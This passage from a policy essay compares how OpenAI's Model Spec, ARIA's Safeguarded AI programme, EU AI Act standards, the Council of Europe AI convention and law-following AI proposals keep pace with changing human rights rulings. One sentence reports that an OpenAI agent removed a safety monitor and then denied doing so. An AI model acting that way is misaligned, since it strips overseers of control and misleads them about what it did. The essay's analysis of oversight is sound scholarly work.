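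The 2025 version also contained a rule that the model should default to inaction when root-level principles conflict. This is sensible for a chatbot that might otherwise help someone build a weapon, but it would be a poor rule for software with positive duties, such as screening migrants for vulnerability.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a revision to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves it. The usual reasons for revision are public feedback, problems found in testing, new products, and changes in company policy. Court rulings are not listed, though a ruling could lead to a revision by changing company policy.

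OpenAI compares the Spec with a written constitution and its case law. The drafters of a constitution cannot foresee every case, as Hart would have agreed, so people need rulings and clarifications, and published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". But OpenAI writes the Spec, rules on the hard cases and approves the amendments, whereas the governments that wrote the European Convention do not decide the cases under it. OpenAI does consult the public, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company asked people where they disagreed with the latest version, but those who disagree have no independent body to appeal to.

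The text of OpenAI's Model Spec can change quickly. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models do now. It keeps the versions public but, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, does not announce every update in a blog post, so outsiders have to check for changes. The models take longer to change, because training may lag behind the text and may also teach them things OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI has published test scenarios to measure how far its models' behaviour differs from the Spec. It admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin adds that a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A revised sentence about rights is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only weak evidence of what a model will do.

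### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has a programme on formal verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, led the programme at the start. He hoped to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that companies should deploy it only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks such guarantees.

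The programme has since changed its plans. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leadership said it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning because ordinary AI progress was likely to supply many of the same capabilities. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

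Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. Ammann's longer list of possible applications runs from operating-system kernels to vaccine supply chains and hospital triage, but includes no specification of a human right. The tools could still be useful for one, since they include version control for specifications, with a record of earlier branches, and proof checking that does not restart whenever someone adds a fact. Both would shorten the delay between a judgment and a new certificate, but neither would detect that a judgment had been made.

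One example specification in the thesis limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. It suits a power grid controller, which should not make a blackout more likely. For positive duties, it has the same defect as OpenAI's default to inaction, because a system that does nothing fully satisfies it.

Ammann proposes that the people affected by specifications should write them, with help from AI. Software would help them state their goals, find hidden assumptions and revise the specifications as they learn more. Groups that disagreed about acceptable risks would deliberate, and methods from bargaining theory would combine their preferences. ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as law, economics and practical philosophy to work on this part of the programme. The aim is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

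That is a good aim for an energy grid but less suitable for rights, which protect people whom the public may not care about. Gathering local preferences on the Isle of Man in 1977 would probably have produced a specification that allowed birching. Ammann's words "on reflection" are meant to help here, and perhaps the islanders would have changed their minds after long discussion with boys like Anthony Tyrer. But someone would have to decide when they had reflected enough. The thesis raises the need for people to be able to contest such systems but does not yet propose a body to hear their challenges.

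### Standards under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, refers to rights much more directly. One of its purposes is to protect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including some used in border control, must identify and reduce risks to those rights. Courts develop the Charter's meaning through their judgments, so these parts of the Act follow changing law.

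Engineers need more specific requirements, which the Act relies on technical standards to supply. The European Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. If the Commission then publishes a standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The published reference is to a dated edition, so the Act combines a dynamic reference to rights with a static reference to the text that companies will read.

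CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard at least every five years. Writing one is also slow. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, and the organisations missed the April 2025 deadline. A company could therefore follow a standard for years after a court changed its interpretation of a right, and still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

Some safeguards allow earlier action, but they all depend on somebody noticing that a ruling matters. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's reference. The Commission may also write "common specifications" if the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Some organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment if it goes out of date.

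Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a more basic objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards organisations, which have little experience of fundamental rights. The objection is persuasive where a standard sets a cut-off, such as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between ethnic groups. It is weaker where a standard only requires a company to keep records or test its system, since those requirements can still apply if the meaning of a right changes.

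### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which the Strasbourg Court is part of, has its own treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. States outside Europe can join.

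The treaty requires each party to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with its existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law, rather than creating a new list of rights. A new judgment from the European Court of Human Rights therefore changes what the treaty requires of a European party without an amendment. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to address risks from other companies.

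In November 2024, a committee of the Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems. Assessors study the setting in which a system will operate, consult people it may affect, estimate the likely harm to their rights, and plan how to reduce it. They repeat the work as the system or its setting changes. The method is not binding, and governments may use another.

HUDERIA could fill a gap in the dated-versions design for a verified system, since its assessors might be the people who notice a ruling. But the assessment produces a judgement about risks in a particular setting, written in ordinary language, so someone would still have to write the next version of the formal specification, φ(t+1).

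### AI that follows the law as it stands

Legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. These agents would comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The focus on government is relevant to human rights because an agent working there would act for the state, as an official does.

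O'Keefe and colleagues reject the idea that engineers must first translate laws into code. Current models can read legal texts and reason about them, so an agent could work from the law itself. There would then be no formula for an engineer to revise after each judgment or for a verifier to check.

Following the law is difficult when the law is unsettled. From 2021 until November 2026, nobody knew for certain whether Poland could return people to Belarus without examining their asylum claims. An agent that followed the last Grand Chamber ruling on the subject, *Ilias and Ahmed*, would have refused to carry out these removals, while one that correctly predicted the next ruling would have carried out some of them before any court had allowed them. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as a first step that leaves many questions unanswered. For violations as serious as exposure to torture,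 an agent should surely refuse even if it thinks the chance of illegality is well below 50%, but someone has to choose the exact threshold because the law does not specify one.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, proposes that AI systems follow rules made by legitimate institutions and use lawyers' methods of interpretation when those rules do not clearly settle a case. These methods would make an agent's reasoning easier to criticise, but the answer could still be uncertain, since the judges in *Sheffield and Horsham* knew the methods well and still disagreed.

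Both proposals also depend on which law the agent follows. In 1972, an agent that followed only Manx law would have had no reason to object to Anthony Tyrer's birching.

### Text, editor and speed

| Approach | Text it refers to | Who may update it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Its own values; in 2023 also the Universal Declaration | Anthropic | Whenever it chooses; the two versions are 32 months apart |
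| OpenAI's Model Spec | Its own principles, and "applicable laws" | OpenAI for the principles; legislatures and courts for the laws | Often within months for the text; models may lag |
| Safeguarded AI | Whatever specification people write for each system | The programme hopes for the people affected | No fixed interval; the tools should speed up new proofs |
| AI Act standards | The EU Charter, through dated standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Normally a review within five years |
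| Council of Europe convention | Each party's existing human rights obligations | Courts, treaty bodies and the states | At once for the duty; later for the assessment |
| Law-following AI | The law in force | Legislatures and courts | At once, if the agent learns of the change |

The companies can revise their documents fastest, but nobody outside them has to agree to the changes. The EU's standards pass through a public legal process and may be the slowest to change. The last two approaches in the table refer to the law itself, which in principle avoids this trade-off between speed and outside agreement. The delay then falls on whoever has to find out what the law now is.

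The judgments of 24 November 2026 illustrate the differences. Suppose a Polish border agency uses a language model to help decide whom to return to Belarus. If Poland is a party to the Council of Europe's treaty, its duty under that treaty changes that day. A law-following agent should start screening people for vulnerability and stop asking about Belarus's asylum procedure, provided someone has given it the judgments. OpenAI's reference to applicable laws has much the same effect in theory, although its red lines don't change. Anthropic's constitution doesn't change either, and a model trained on it might reasonably hesitate to help remove people like the four Cubans, whatever the Court now permits. An AI Act standard written before the judgments would not mention them until its next edition.
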